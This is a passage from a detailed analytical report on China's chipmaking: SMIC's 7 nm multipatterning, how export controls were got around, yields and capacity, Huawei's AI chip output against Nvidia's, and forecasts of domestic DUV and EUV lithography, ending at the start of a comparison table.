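Richard Chang, a Texas Instruments veteran who had run a foundry in Taiwan, founded SMIC in Shanghai in 2000 and hired hundreds of Taiwanese engineers. TSMC sued twice over trade secrets, and SMIC agreed to pay $175 million in 2005 and another $200 million, plus shares, in 2009. SMIC remained years behind TSMC.

SMIC's most important recruit was Liang Mong Song, who had worked under Shang-Yi Chiang at TSMC. Liang officially joined Samsung in 2011 and helped it jump from 28 nm to 14 nm, which won it orders for an iPhone processor. TSMC sued, and a court barred him from working for Samsung until 2016. He became SMIC's co-chief executive in October 2017 and brought a team of 200 engineers, according to Wccftech's *SMIC & Chinese Pursuit of Latest 5nm Chip Process Will Be Gutted*.

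SMIC began volume production at 14 nm about two years later. Clarke gives Liang much of the credit in *SMIC doesn’t know whether co-CEO will resign*. Liang threatened to resign when SMIC made Chiang its deputy chairman in December 2020, but he stayed, and Chiang left within a year.

Seven industry experts whom CSET surveyed in 2021 rated skilled people as China's most important bottleneck in chipmaking equipment, according to AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*. SMIC's history suggests that skilled people matter as much in running a fab as in making the equipment, though SMIC had already bought good machines when Liang arrived.

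### How to print 7 nm without EUV

The smallest spacing between lines that a lithography machine can print in one exposure is about

p = 2 × k × λ / NA,

where λ is the wavelength of the light, NA measures how wide a cone of light the lens can use, and k depends on the process and cannot go below 0.25. Immersion DUV has a wavelength of 193 nm and an NA of 1.35, so with a k of 0.28 the limit is 80 nm. EUV has a wavelength of 13.5 nm and an NA of 0.33. Even with an easier k of 0.4, it can print lines 33 nm apart.

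SMIC achieves line spacings below 80 nm by multipatterning. Engineers print a set of lines, coat them with a thin film, and etch the film away everywhere except on the sides of each line. They then remove the original lines, leaving two thin walls of film for each one and halving the spacing from 80 nm to 40 nm. Repeating the process gives four lines for each original and a spacing as small as 20 nm. Further exposures cut the lines to length.

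Ahmad and Wagner (2026), in *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?*, cut open a Huawei phone processor, the Kirin 9030, and measured its wiring. SMIC made the chip on N+3, its third 7 nm process. Some of the upper wiring has a spacing of 80–82 nm, which needs one exposure. Two lower layers, at 38 and 40 nm, are consistent with double patterning, and the finest wires, at 32.5 nm, are consistent with quadruple patterning. The finest wiring in TSMC's comparable process, N6, has a wider spacing of about 40 nm.

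Each repetition adds deposition, etching, cleaning and measurement steps, each of which can introduce defects. The repetition also makes the width of the final lines depend on the thickness of several films. The finest wires on the Kirin alternate between about 21.5 and 24 nm wide, a difference of more than 10%.

Output falls too, because the extra exposures take up machine time. If a process needs 50 immersion exposures per wafer instead of 40, for example, the same machines can process 20% fewer wafers.

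N+3 has about 113 million transistors per square millimetre, slightly more than N6 but only half as many as the 3 nm process Nvidia uses for Rubin. Density is also a poor indicator of power use. One of Apple's low-power processor cores is 20% faster at integer calculations than the Kirin's best core and draws 1 watt, compared with 4.5 for the Kirin core. Part of that difference comes from Apple's better design.

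### What each control stopped and left open

| Date | Control | What it stopped | What it left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2018 | US blacklisting of the memory maker JHICC | American tools for one company | all other Chinese chipmakers |
| 2019 | Dutch block on an EUV machine for SMIC, under US pressure | EUV | all DUV machines |
| May 2019 to September 2020 | US blacklisting of Huawei, then a ban on foundries using American technology to make its chips | Huawei's orders at TSMC | production at SMIC, and purchases through intermediaries |
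| December 2020 | US blacklisting of SMIC | American items needed only for 10 nm and below | Dutch and Japanese machines, and many American ones |
| October 2022 | US rules on AI chips and chipmaking | Nvidia's A100 and better; American tools and staff for advanced fabs | slightly weaker Nvidia chips; Dutch and Japanese machines |
| July 2023 | Japanese licensing of 23 types of equipment | unlicensed sales of advanced tools | older tools |
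| September 2023 | Dutch licensing of ASML's NXT:2000i and newer immersion machines | most sales from 2024 | shipments already licensed for 2023; the older NXT:1980Di |
| October 2023 | wider US rules | the weaker Nvidia chips; the NXT:1980Di for advanced fabs | the NXT:1980Di for other fabs |
| December 2024 | US rules on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and more tools | legal imports of advanced HBM | purchases before the deadline; the memory maker CXMT |
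| January 2025 | US rule making foundries check who their customers are | easy use of front companies at TSMC | better-disguised orders |
| April 2025 | Dutch licensing of more measuring equipment | unlicensed sales of those tools | older immersion machines, with a licence |
| May to July 2025 | US limits on chip design software | most sales to China for under two months | Chinese software, and foreign tools after the limits ended |

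China imported about 180 DUV machines between 2021 and 2024, according to AI Futures Project. It bought many NXT:1980Di machines, which can make 7 nm chips by multipatterning. Japan and the Netherlands often matched new US controls about six months later or not at all, so Chinese firms could order years' worth of equipment in the meantime (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, 2025).

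The US announced its HBM controls on 2 December 2024 but did not require full compliance until the 31st, which gave memory suppliers a month to keep shipping. Patel and colleagues estimate that Samsung shipped 7 million stacks to China in that month. With other purchases, China built up 13 million stacks, enough for 1.6 million of Huawei's Ascend 910C AI chips.

Huawei also got around its ban at TSMC by ordering through another company, Sophgo, and obtained more than 2.9 million AI processor dies this way. A die is a single piece of silicon, and a 910C contains two. Some of the progress attributed to SMIC in 2024 and 2025 therefore came from dies that TSMC made.

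### SMIC's yield and capacity

SMIC does not publish its yield at 7 nm. Wccftech's *China’s Huawei Can Make ~750,000 Advanced AI Chips Despite US Sanctions* reports that in early 2025 the think tank CSIS put it at about 20% for fully working chips, and that CSIS's industry sources said about 75% of 910Cs survived packaging. If the 20% applies to the 910C's dies, which are about 6.65 cm² each, the simple yield formula gives 0.24 defects per cm², which is probably better than SMIC's reputation would suggest. At that defect density, a 1.37 cm² phone processor would have a yield of 72%.

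These figures help explain why Huawei's 2026 chip, the Ascend 950, has less computing power than the 910C. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* (2025) suggests that SMIC and other Chinese fabs were struggling to make high-performance chips. But the 950 also uses much smaller dies, about 4 cm² each. At 0.24 defects per cm², a wafer would supply about 20 finished 950s but only about six 910Cs. By their specifications, a 910C has about 80% of the computing power of Nvidia's 2022 H100, and a 950 has about 50%. Huawei would therefore get about twice as much computing power from each wafer by making the 950.

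Estimates of capacity differ widely. Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to be able to process 45,000 wafers a month at 7 nm and below by the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and called this conservative. TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026) cites sources who told Nikkei in February 2026 that all of China was producing fewer than 20,000 wafers, presumably per month, and aimed for 100,000 within one to two years.

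The estimates differ partly because some measure capacity and others measure output, and a fab with all its machines installed can take a year or more to use them fully. A rough count of demand suggests that the lower figure is plausible. At the yields above, the million or so Ascend 950s that Huawei is expected to make in 2026 would need about 4,400 wafers a month. If Huawei also sold 40 million phones with SMIC processors, the processors would need another 10,000. That would leave very little for other designers if China made 20,000 wafers a month, but plenty if it made 60,000. In July, *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) described a shortage. The count is sensitive to yield, though, and chips made on newer processes such as N+3 may need many more wafers.

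At the government's direction, SMIC is licensing its two latest 7 nm processes to Hua Hong, China's second-largest foundry, according to Ahmad and Wagner. Hua Hong expects to make several thousand wafers a month by the end of 2026, according to heise online's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production*.

There is no good evidence that SMIC is producing 5 nm chips in volume. Some reports count SMIC's N+3 process as 5 nm, but TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) found it much less dense than TSMC's and Samsung's 5 nm processes. A press report reposted on SemiWiki predicted a 5 nm yield of about 30% but didn't give the chip size. AI Futures Project says SMIC has apparently not reached a viable yield. The best estimate of SMIC's true 5 nm capacity in 2026 is therefore close to zero.

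### Huawei's output and Nvidia's

Estimates of Huawei's AI chip output in 2025 ranged from the US Commerce Department's 200,000 to Patel and colleagues' 805,000. Epoch AI also puts it at about 800,000. The Commerce Department was estimating how many chips China could make, so it may have left out those with TSMC dies. Some analysts count dies and others count finished chips, which gives half the total for a two-die product. Timing also affects the estimates, because many wafers started in one year become products in the next. JP Morgan's analysts estimate that a chip takes six months to make and two more to package, according to Tom's Hardware.

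The Council on Foreign Relations also seems to have made a mistake in citing SemiAnalysis, the research firm where Patel and colleagues work, for a 2025 figure of 200,000–300,000. The firm's report gives a similar number, 250,000–300,000, as the number of 910Cs that Chinese-made HBM could support in 2026. The higher estimate for 2025 is more convincing because it accounts for stockpiles of foreign dies and memory.

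Epoch AI's median estimates for 2026 are 1.5 million chips from Huawei and 5.9 million from Nvidia. Because Nvidia's chips are much more powerful, Huawei's output has less than 4% of the computing power of Nvidia's, equivalent to about 880,000 H100s compared with 23 million. These figures are based on the chips' specifications, and the real gap is probably larger because Huawei's software is less mature.

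The Council on Foreign Relations expects Huawei's share to fall to 1–2% in 2027. *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread* (Ma, 2026) reports that in September Huawei moved its next chip, the Ascend 960DT, forward by three quarters to early 2027. If Huawei keeps to that schedule, the forecast could be too low, although an earlier launch does not increase the supply of memory.

### Memory is scarcer than logic

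Patel and colleagues predicted in 2025 that Huawei's output would fall to about 300,000 chips in 2026 because it would run out of foreign HBM. Epoch AI similarly estimates that Chinese HBM will support only about 240,000 of Huawei's chips in 2026, but Huawei has found other memory for many more. About 750,000 use a slower kind of memory, which is adequate for processing a user's prompt but poor for generating the answer. Another 430,000 use the remaining stockpile and HBM smuggled in 2025, and 80,000 use newly smuggled HBM. The smuggling figures are speculative, since Epoch AI inferred them from unusual jumps in two distributors' revenue.

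Most of China's HBM comes from CXMT, which was founded in 2016. It hired engineers from Samsung, SK hynix and Micron, and foreign toolmakers taught it parts of the process, according to Patel and colleagues. In 2024 it stockpiled years' worth of tools because it expected the US to blacklist it, which had not happened by September 2025.

CXMT is large but has only recently turned to HBM. SemiAnalysis expects it to increase the wafers it devotes to HBM from 5,000 a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 by the end of 2026 and 100,000 by the end of 2028. Epoch AI calculates that if Huawei used only Chinese HBM, its output would still be about 1% of Nvidia's in 2028.

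More HBM alone would not let Huawei match Nvidia's 2026 output. That would take about 45 million Ascend 950s, or about 190,000 wafers a month at the yields assumed above, which is several times even the highest estimate of SMIC's capacity. HBM limits Huawei now, but SMIC's capacity would become the limit long before Huawei caught up. Smaller designers that rely on the wafers Huawei leaves may already be short of both HBM and wafers.

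### Parts, repairs and Chinese toolmakers

SMIC's imported machines need spare parts and regular service. The United States has pressed ASML to stop maintaining its advanced machines in China, but the Dutch government had not agreed when Tom's Hardware's *ASML CEO says China is 10 to 15 years behind in chipmaking* appeared. ASML wants to keep doing the work itself because Chinese technicians could learn how the machines are built if they took over. The MATCH Act, a bill in Congress, would ban servicing at SMIC and several other firms.

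Chinese fabs are preparing by hiring independent engineers and buying parts on the grey market, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*. A ban would probably reduce output gradually as machines drifted out of adjustment and broke down. Nobody outside the fabs knows how many parts they have stockpiled.

China is less dependent on imports for etching and deposition, which multipatterning uses heavily. Naura, China's largest toolmaker, had revenue of 27.1 billion yuan (almost $4 billion) in the first three quarters of 2025, up from 6.1 billion in all of 2020. The American firm KLA had revenue of more than $9 billion in the same period, so Tom's Hardware's ranking of Naura as fifth in the world, ahead of KLA, looks wrong. AMEC, which specialises in etching, increased its revenue by more than 30% in 2025.

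Chinese tools made up 35% of Chinese fabs' equipment purchases in 2025, up from about 10% three years earlier. Their share was above 40% in etching and deposition, 25% in measurement and 18% in lithography, mostly for older chips and packaging. Since the end of 2025, fabs that add capacity have had to buy at least half of their equipment from Chinese suppliers.

The controls gave fabs a reason to try these toolmakers' machines, and processing customers' wafers gave the toolmakers data to improve them. But sales don't show which steps the tools perform, because a fab can buy Chinese etchers for its easy layers and keep its American ones for the finest wires. In March 2026, a co-founder of SMIC and the heads of Naura and other leading firms called China's tool industry "small, fragmented, and weak".

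### The lag is growing

| Process | TSMC | SMIC | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 nm (TSMC's 16 nm) | mid-2015 | end of 2019 | over 4 years |
| 7 nm, first simple chip | 2018 | 2021 | 3 years |
| 7 nm, phone processor | 2018 | 2023 | 5 years |
| 5 nm | 2020 | not yet; perhaps 2028 | over 6 years so far; perhaps 8 |

SMIC's first 7 nm product was a bitcoin-mining chip, which repeats a small circuit many times and needs hardly any SRAM, the on-chip memory that Rapidus has struggled with. Huawei's Kirin 9000S phone processor, launched in 2023, is a fairer comparison. By that measure, SMIC's lag grew from a little over four years at 14 nm to five at 7 nm, and it is already more than six at 5 nm.

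The 2028 date is an inference from Huawei's plan to release the Ascend 970 late that year. Epoch AI thinks the chip will probably use SMIC's next process, N+4. Ahmad and Wagner estimate that N+4 could match the density of TSMC's 5 nm process, but only if SMIC extends quadruple patterning to more layers. They expect this step to be harder and slower than the last one.

SMIC's lag began to grow at about the point where TSMC adopted EUV, which is consistent with the lack of EUV holding SMIC back. SMIC might have slowed down anyway, since Samsung and Intel also struggled at these nodes even though they had every machine they wanted. But the extra patterning in SMIC's N+3 process is hard to explain except by its lack of EUV.

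SMIC's progress so far shows how quickly a well-funded company can catch up while it still has foreign machines, parts and experienced recruits. SMIC made a 7 nm phone processor five years after TSMC did. A Chinese fab that also had to wait for Chinese lithography machines would need longer.

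## China's attempt to build its own lithography machines

The Chinese state has supported work on lithography machines since at least 2002, when Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE) set out to build one, but SMIC still prints its best chips on Dutch machines. Chinese toolmakers are much further along in etching and deposition, so lithography will probably determine when China can make advanced chips without foreign equipment.

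### How an EUV machine prints a chip

In an EUV machine, a generator releases about 50,000 droplets of molten tin a second into a vacuum chamber, and a powerful laser turns each one into plasma at around 200,000°C. The plasma emits light with a wavelength of 13.5 nm. A curved mirror collects the light, and further mirrors shape the beam, reflect it off the mask and project a shrunken image of the mask's pattern onto the wafer.

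The machine needs a vacuum because air absorbs EUV light. Glass absorbs it too, so the machine uses mirrors instead of the lenses found in DUV machines. Nikkei Asia's *Can China build its own ASML?* describes the projection mirror from the German company Zeiss as the smoothest surface humans have ever made. Even such mirrors reflect only about 70% of the light. If the beam bounces eleven times, about 2% of the light (0.7^11) reaches the wafer.

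The source therefore has to be extremely bright. The resist on a wafer needs a certain amount of light, so a dim source means long exposures and few wafers an hour. Chipmakers long insisted that they needed 250 watts, enough for 125 wafers an hour, according to *ASML Claims Major EUV Milestone*. Finer patterns need more light per square centimetre, so APS's *2024 Newsletter* (2024) ties EUV's financial viability closely to source power.

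The machine also has to put the light in exactly the right place. During an exposure, the mask and the wafer move in opposite directions at high speed so that the beam sweeps the pattern across the chip. In ASML's newest machines, the stage that carries the wafer checks and corrects its position 20,000 times a second, to within a nanometre.

According to AI Futures Project, each of ASML's EUV machines has more than 100,000 components, and the company has 5,100 suppliers. Christophe Fouquet, ASML's chief executive, told Nikkei Asia that the people who work on the light source mostly don't know how the optics work. A rival that hires a light-source engineer therefore gets little help with the optics. ASML owns Cymer, which makes its light sources, and almost a quarter of the Zeiss subsidiary that makes its optics. It also forbids its core suppliers to sell EUV components to anyone else.

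### ASML's long wait between light and production

| Year | Milestone | Years before 5 nm production |
|---|---|---|
| 1997 | An American consortium begins commercial EUV development (ASML joins in 1999) | 23 |
| 2006 | ASML ships its first demonstration tools | 14 |
| 2008 | AMD and IBM make a working test chip with one EUV layer | 12 |
| 2010 | ASML completes a full prototype, the NXE:3100 | 10 |
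| 2017 | ASML ships its first machine for high-volume production | 3 |
| 2019 | TSMC and Samsung use EUV in volume, at 7 nm | 1 |
| 2020 | TSMC uses EUV in volume at 5 nm | 0 |

ASML's first prototype took 23 hours to produce one wafer in 2006, according to doc.surf. To reach 125 wafers an hour, ASML had to make the process almost 3,000 times as fast.

A machine that had made a working test chip was also still far from ready for production. Engineers can make one good chip by going slowly, replacing parts and ignoring the failures, but a fab needs a machine that finishes a wafer every half-minute, day and night, and aligns each layer with the one before. Chipmakers had to develop resists, masks and inspection methods for the new wavelength, and they needed early machines to test them on.

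ASML could keep funding the long development of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography partly because Intel, TSMC and Samsung invested in it. CSET's *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography* concludes that EUV needed large amounts of patient private capital and that government support was essential at various points. Canon and Nikon never brought a commercial EUV machine to market.

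ASML has since gone through the same stages again with High-NA EUV, a version that prints finer patterns. It shipped the first machine in late 2023 and exposed the first wafer almost a year later, according to Wccftech's *The Future Of EUV*. By December 2025, High-NA machines had processed 500,000 wafers. AI News reports that they were working about 80% of the time and that ASML still expected chipmakers to need two to three years to fully integrate them into volume production. Full integration would therefore come four to five years after the first shipment, even though ASML had already brought an earlier generation of EUV into production and had the world's best chipmakers as customers.

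### SMEE's unwanted machines

SMEE's original task was to build a DUV machine that used 193 nm light without immersion. The company fell well short of that goal, and the government started another programme in 2008. In the early 2010s SMEE earned about $50 million from a simpler machine, then dropped it for lack of interest.

Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE) built a prototype of a 90 nm machine in 2011. Tom's Hardware describes this model as in mass production by 2025, while AI Futures Project says it has had no commercial sales. Few chipmakers seem to want it. An executive at another Chinese toolmaker told Nikkei Asia that he had visited a client whose SMEE machine still did not work properly after a year in the fab. SMEE has done better with machines for chip packaging, and in 2025 it moved that business into a separate company, AMIES.

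In December 2023 a shareholder in SMEE announced that the company had built a 28 nm machine, then deleted the announcement. No fab is known to use one. Two years later SMEE won a government contract worth about $16 million for a machine that prints 110 nm features, which is probably a better indication of what the company can deliver.

Chinese fabs had good commercial reasons to avoid SMEE's machines while they could buy from ASML, but the lack of customers kept SMEE from improving. Export controls have given the fabs a reason to try domestic equipment, and SMIC and CXMT have accepted lower yields to do so, according to Nikkei Asia.

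### Five immersion machines in 2026

SMEE now competes with Yuliangsheng, a subsidiary founded in 2022 by SiCarrier, a toolmaker with close ties to Huawei. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that SMIC was testing an immersion DUV machine made by Yuliangsheng. The newspaper compared the machine to the NXT:1950i, an ASML model from about 2008.

In July 2026 The Information reported that a state-backed company in Shanghai had begun producing immersion machines, with about five planned for 2026 and 20 for 2027. Reuters then identified the company as Aishengna, which has absorbed teams from Yuliangsheng and SMEE, according to The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026). SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT were to get the first machines in 2026. DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026)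 says Aishengna had delivered all five by 30 July.

ASML supplies about 130 immersion machines in a typical year. Its best model can expose 330 wafers an hour and align layers to within 2.5 nm. Aishengna has published neither figure for its machine, which reportedly prints 28 nm features in one exposure and can reach 7 nm by multipatterning. The machine still depends on Japanese components, which Japan could restrict. Delays in getting them have held 2026 production to about five machines, according to Tom's Hardware.

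Even so, a few working machines could make a large difference to China. A machine that exposed 140 wafers an hour and ran 80% of the time would make about 80,000 exposures a month, enough for 1,600 wafers at 50 exposures each. The 25 machines planned for 2026 and 2027 could then support 40,000 wafers a month, twice China's reported output of its most advanced chips in early 2026. Nobody has shown that the machines can run at that speed or align well enough for multipatterning. But a fab could use them for its coarser layers and keep its ASML machines for the finest ones, so they could be useful well before they could replace ASML's.

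### EUV light in Shenzhen and Shanghai

In December 2025 Reuters reported that a secret laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype EUV machine. The team finished it in early 2025, according to people familiar with the project, whose accounts Jacobs summarises in *China may have reverse-engineered an EUV machine*. The prototype filled nearly a whole factory floor and generated EUV light, but it had not made a working chip. The government wants working chips from it by 2028, but people close to the project think 2030 is more realistic.

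The laboratory recruited former ASML engineers and gave them false names. It took parts from old ASML, Nikon and Canon machines, some of which came from online auctions. About 100 young engineers take components apart and rebuild them in front of cameras, and earn bonuses when they succeed. This is a good way to gain some of the tacit knowledge that isn't in drawings, but second-hand parts can't supply a production line. A Chinese institute has passed EUV light through its own optical system, though the mirrors are still less accurate and consistent than Zeiss's.

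The prototype came sooner than some had expected. Earlier in 2025 Fouquet had said that China would need "many, many years" to build such a machine, and he may still be right about a commercial one.

Several other teams in China are working on the light source alone. Lin Nan, who once led light-source work at ASML, leads a group in Shanghai whose source converts 3.42% of its laser's energy into EUV light. Tom's Hardware puts the commercial requirement at about 5.5%. A group in Harbin has reached around 100 watts with a different method, compared with roughly 600 watts for ASML's production sources.

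In October 2026 the start-up Langdao Silex showed an EUV light source at a Shanghai trade fair and said that 90% of its components were Chinese. HardverFokusz.hu's *Kínai EUV fényforrás prototípust mutattak be* (2026) reports that the source produces just over 15 watts from a 1,000-watt laser and can run continuously for 100 hours. If 250 watts gives 125 wafers an hour, 15 watts would give about seven or eight. A 250-watt source with the same efficiency would need a laser of almost 17,000 watts. Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, puts mass production three to five years away and identifies power and long-term stability as the main obstacles.

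That estimate covers only the light source. Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University in Seoul, suspects that China publicises such prototypes partly to persuade the United States and its allies that export controls are pointless (Jo, 2026, *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*). He pointed out that a South Korean company could claim a similar breakthrough, since it makes EUV sources for inspection equipment and has printed a pattern with one.

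### A forecast based on ASML's dates

In June 2026, AI Futures Project and The Substrate jointly published the most detailed public forecast of Chinese lithography. They forecast when Chinese immersion DUV machines will enter large-scale commercial use for 7 nm chips, and when Chinese EUV machines will do so for 5 nm chips. A machine that prints a few good chips would not count.

The forecast for China's machines uses two methods. The industry-level method takes the number of years the rest of the world needed to get from the start of development to commercial production, and adds it to the year China started. The product-level method finds the ASML machine most similar to China's best current one, then adds the years ASML and its customers needed from that point.

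| Milestone and method | Time it took elsewhere | Starting point in China | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| DUV, industry, early | 1988 (first DUV research tool) to 2018 (TSMC's 7 nm): 30 years | 2002, SMEE founded | 2032 |
| DUV, industry, late | 1991 (ASML's first DUV machine) to 2018: 27 years | 2011, SMEE's first machine of that type | 2038 |
| DUV, product, early | 2007 to 2015 (ASML's NXT:1980Di): 8 years | 2025, Yuliangsheng's prototype | 2033 |
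| DUV, product, late | 2007 to 2018: 11 years | 2025, Yuliangsheng's prototype | 2036 |
| EUV, industry, early | 1997 to 2020: 23 years | 2015, the Made in China 2025 plan | 2038 |
| EUV, industry, late | 1997 to 2020: 23 years | 2021, Huawei and others step up work | 2044 |
| EUV, product, early | 2008 to 2020: 12 years | 2025, the Shenzhen prototype | 2037 |
| EUV, product, late | 2006 to 2020: 14 years | 2025, the Shenzhen prototype | 2039 |

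Together, the two methods give ranges of 2032–2038 for DUV and 2037–2044 for EUV. The midpoint for DUV is close to 2035 with either method, while the midpoint for EUV is close to 2041 or 2038, depending on the method.

AI Futures Project treats these dates as a starting point to adjust in light of other evidence, but it does not estimate how large the adjustment should be. Some of that evidence favours China. Its engineers already know that tin works, whereas ASML tried xenon first, and they can take apart the DUV machines China has bought. The state's latest chip fund has about $48 billion to invest and explicitly targets lithography. China also needs the machines far more urgently than ASML's first customers did, and better AI could speed up the research.

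Other evidence points to a longer wait. China's suppliers are not world leaders, as Zeiss and the laser maker Trumpf were before work on EUV began. Chinese companies supply less than 1% of the photoresist even for older kinds of DUV light. ASML could also work with TSMC, Samsung and Intel, whose engineers were good at telling whether a fault came from the lithography machine or from another step. SMIC has less experience, and export controls on other equipment could make it harder to test an EUV machine there.

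### How far one company's history can be trusted

The forecast's main weakness is that it relies almost entirely on ASML, and one case can't show whether ASML was fast or slow for this kind of work. The ranges reflect uncertainty about which dates to match but leave out the possibility that China will work at a different speed than ASML did, so they understate the real uncertainty.

Two other cases suggest how much China's pace could change the estimate. In the late 1990s, TSMC took about one and a half years per node while its American competitors took two. If China were faster than ASML by the same proportion, the product-level method would give 2034 or 2035 for EUV. SMIC took almost four years to get from 14 nm to a 7 nm phone processor, which TSMC had done in about three. At that relative pace, EUV would arrive between 2041 and 2044. SMIC was slower even though it knew 7 nm was possible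 and had good imported machines, so knowing that a technology works doesn't guarantee faster development. China's decades of work on jet engines are another reason not to assume fast progress.

The choice of dates is also somewhat arbitrary. The forecast's earliest DUV date comes from matching SMEE's founding in 2002 with the delivery of a research tool in 1988, although SMEE had no tool to deliver when it was founded. It would also be reasonable to count from the first immersion machine. ASML shipped its first in 2004, 14 years before TSMC's 7 nm process. Adding 14 years to Yuliangsheng's 2025 prototype gives 2039, later than any DUV date in the forecast.

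For DUV, though, the forecast is more likely to be too late. In 2007, chipmakers were still several nodes away from needing a 7 nm machine, so ASML had no customer for one. Part of the 8 to 11 years that followed reflects the normal pace of the industry. SMIC already has a 7 nm process and wants machines for it now. If Aishengna's machines perform well in their fab tests, China could reach the DUV milestone before 2032.

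That argument is weaker for EUV, because ASML's customers wanted EUV machines years before ASML could deliver them. But ASML also needed its machines to be profitable for buyers, and the Chinese state may accept unprofitable ones. Suppose a slow, unreliable EUV machine exposed 30 wafers an hour and worked half the time. For chips with 15 EUV layers, it could support about 700 wafers a month. That would be a bad investment for TSMC, but 30 such machines would give China about 21,000 wafers a month. If the state were willing to pay for them, China could start production several years earlier than ASML's history suggests.

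July's production news did not refute AI Futures Project's forecast, although ChinaTechNews.com's *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026) presented the news as an embarrassment for the group. The forecast already accounted for Yuliangsheng's plan to mass-produce a 28 nm machine in 2027. Aishengna's five machines bring that step forward by a few months, but no one has yet shown that they can make 7 nm chips at scale.

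### Why forecasters are more than a decade apart

| Source | What has to happen | Date or chance |
|---|---|---|
| UBS | high-volume manufacturing of Chinese immersion DUV machines | 2028–2031 |
| Dylan Patel | fully indigenised DUV machines | by 2030 |
| AI Futures Project | Chinese DUV machines in large-scale use for 7 nm | 2032–2038 |
| Chinese government | working chips from the Shenzhen EUV prototype | 2028 |
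| People close to the Shenzhen project | the same | 2030 |
| Dylan Patel | pre-commercial EUV machines | by 2030 |
| Metaculus | EUV in volume production at a Chinese fab | 87% before 2033 |
| UBS | a viable Chinese alternative to ASML's EUV machines | not before about 2036 |
| AI Futures Project | Chinese EUV machines in large-scale use for 5 nm | 2037–2044 |

DUV forecasts differ mostly because forecasters are counting different milestones. The Swiss bank UBS expects Chinese companies to mass-produce immersion machines within two to five years, but those could be 28 nm machines. AI Futures Project expects a similar machine in 2027, and its later dates are for 7 nm production. Both forecasts are consistent with a proposal from senior figures in China's chip industry, who by 2030 want stable 14 nm production on domestic equipment and only a trial run of a fully domestic 7 nm line.

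TNW's *UBS says China is unlikely to match ASML's top tool this decade*, which relies on Bloomberg's account of the UBS note, reports that China will have no viable EUV alternative "within a decade", which means not before about 2036. The article's title suggests an earlier limit of about 2030.

The note's reasoning supports the later date. UBS analysts studied patents for light sources and lasers and concluded that China was "at a similar stage to ASML in 2004", according to a Bloomberg report quoted in Tom's Hardware's *China's EUV technology 'at a similar stage to ASML in 2004'*. ASML's machines went into volume use 15 years later, and the same interval starting in 2026 would end in 2041. This is close to the AI Futures Project forecast, but the two estimates aren't independent because both measure China against ASML. Patents may also understate China's progress, since a secret laboratory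 has good reason not to file them.

ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said in 2024 that China was 10 to 15 years behind. If China needed that long to match ASML's 2024 technology, it would do so between 2034 and 2039. Fouquet knows the technology well, but he also has an interest in reassuring ASML's investors.

Patel's EUV forecast and the Shenzhen targets are both compatible with the AI Futures Project forecast, although Patel's sounds much more optimistic. Patel predicts "pre-commercial" machines, a term that could describe any of ASML's EUV machines from 2006 until 2019. The Shenzhen targets are for working chips, which ASML's customers first made with EUV about 12 years before 5 nm production. If China made a working chip in 2028 and then took the same 12 years, it would reach 5 nm production in 2040.

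Forecasters on Metaculus, a public prediction site, disagree with it. In June 2026, 51 of them put the chance that a Chinese fab would be using EUV in volume production by the end of 2032 at 87%, according to Metaculus' *Will a Chinese fab have a volume production process that uses EUV*. The question is somewhat easier than the AI Futures Project milestone. It doesn't require 5 nm, which saves one year on ASML's timeline, and its title doesn't specify a Chinese machine, so an imported one might count. But with a Chinese machine, China would have to go from the 2025 prototype to volume production in under eight years, when ASML took 11 to 13.

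At the more generous pace of High-NA EUV, volume production would follow the first chips by four or five years. If the Shenzhen machine produced its first chips in 2028, as planned, China would reach volume production in 2032 or 2033. If the first chips came in 2030, it would do so in 2034 or 2035. The Metaculus question could therefore resolve positively if nearly everything went well, but a probability of 87% is far too high given the possible delays.

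Metaculus forecasters may also be underestimating the time between having a machine and using it in production. On a related question, 55 of them gave a 90% chance that a Chinese EUV machine would be on the market by 2033. That is only three points higher than the chance of volume production, although ASML's customers had machines for over a decade before they used EUV in volume. The estimate on another question was that China would acquire domestic EUV in May 2027, but AI Futures Project notes that a single prototype might satisfy a question about a "fully functional" machine.

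In 2024 the Forecasting Initiative at RAND, an American research institute, tried to avoid such ambiguity by specifying how fast a machine must work. It asked the public to forecast whether a Chinese organisation would produce an immersion DUV machine that could process at least 140 wafers an hour before 2026, and an EUV machine that could process at least 90 an hour before 2030. The DUV threshold was about half the speed of ASML's latest model at the time.

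In May 2026, RAND's *How to Forecast China's Lithography Leap* compared the crowd's forecasts with those of a Delphi panel, in which experts give estimates, discuss their reasons and then revise them. The experts were slightly more accurate and put more emphasis on how little time China had, according to ThinkTankWeekly's summary (2026). Only the DUV deadline had passed by then, so this result is very weak evidence about who will be right on EUV. Because the answer to the DUV question was no, a group that was more pessimistic about everything would also have done better.

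By the end of 2027, it should be clear whether Aishengna has delivered close to 20 machines and whether SMIC uses them on wafers it sells. If the Shenzhen prototype exposes its first wafer before 2028, the government's target will look much more realistic.

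## What the cases show together, and a dated forecast

Lonza started making Moderna's vaccine within eight months of agreeing to. China's first production immersion machines appeared 24 years after SMEE set out to build a DUV machine. Most of the other cases fall between these two, and comparing them gives a starting point for forecasting when future events will happen.

### The cases side by side

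In this table, parity means matching the leader's quality at a useful volume or, for vaccines, reaching the planned output. Slippage is the time from the middle of the period first promised to the actual or latest date.

| Case | Type | Did the technology's owner help? | Years to first output | Years to parity | Slippage in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford's vaccine at Serum | transfer to an expert | yes | 0.3 | 1.3 | about 0.5 |
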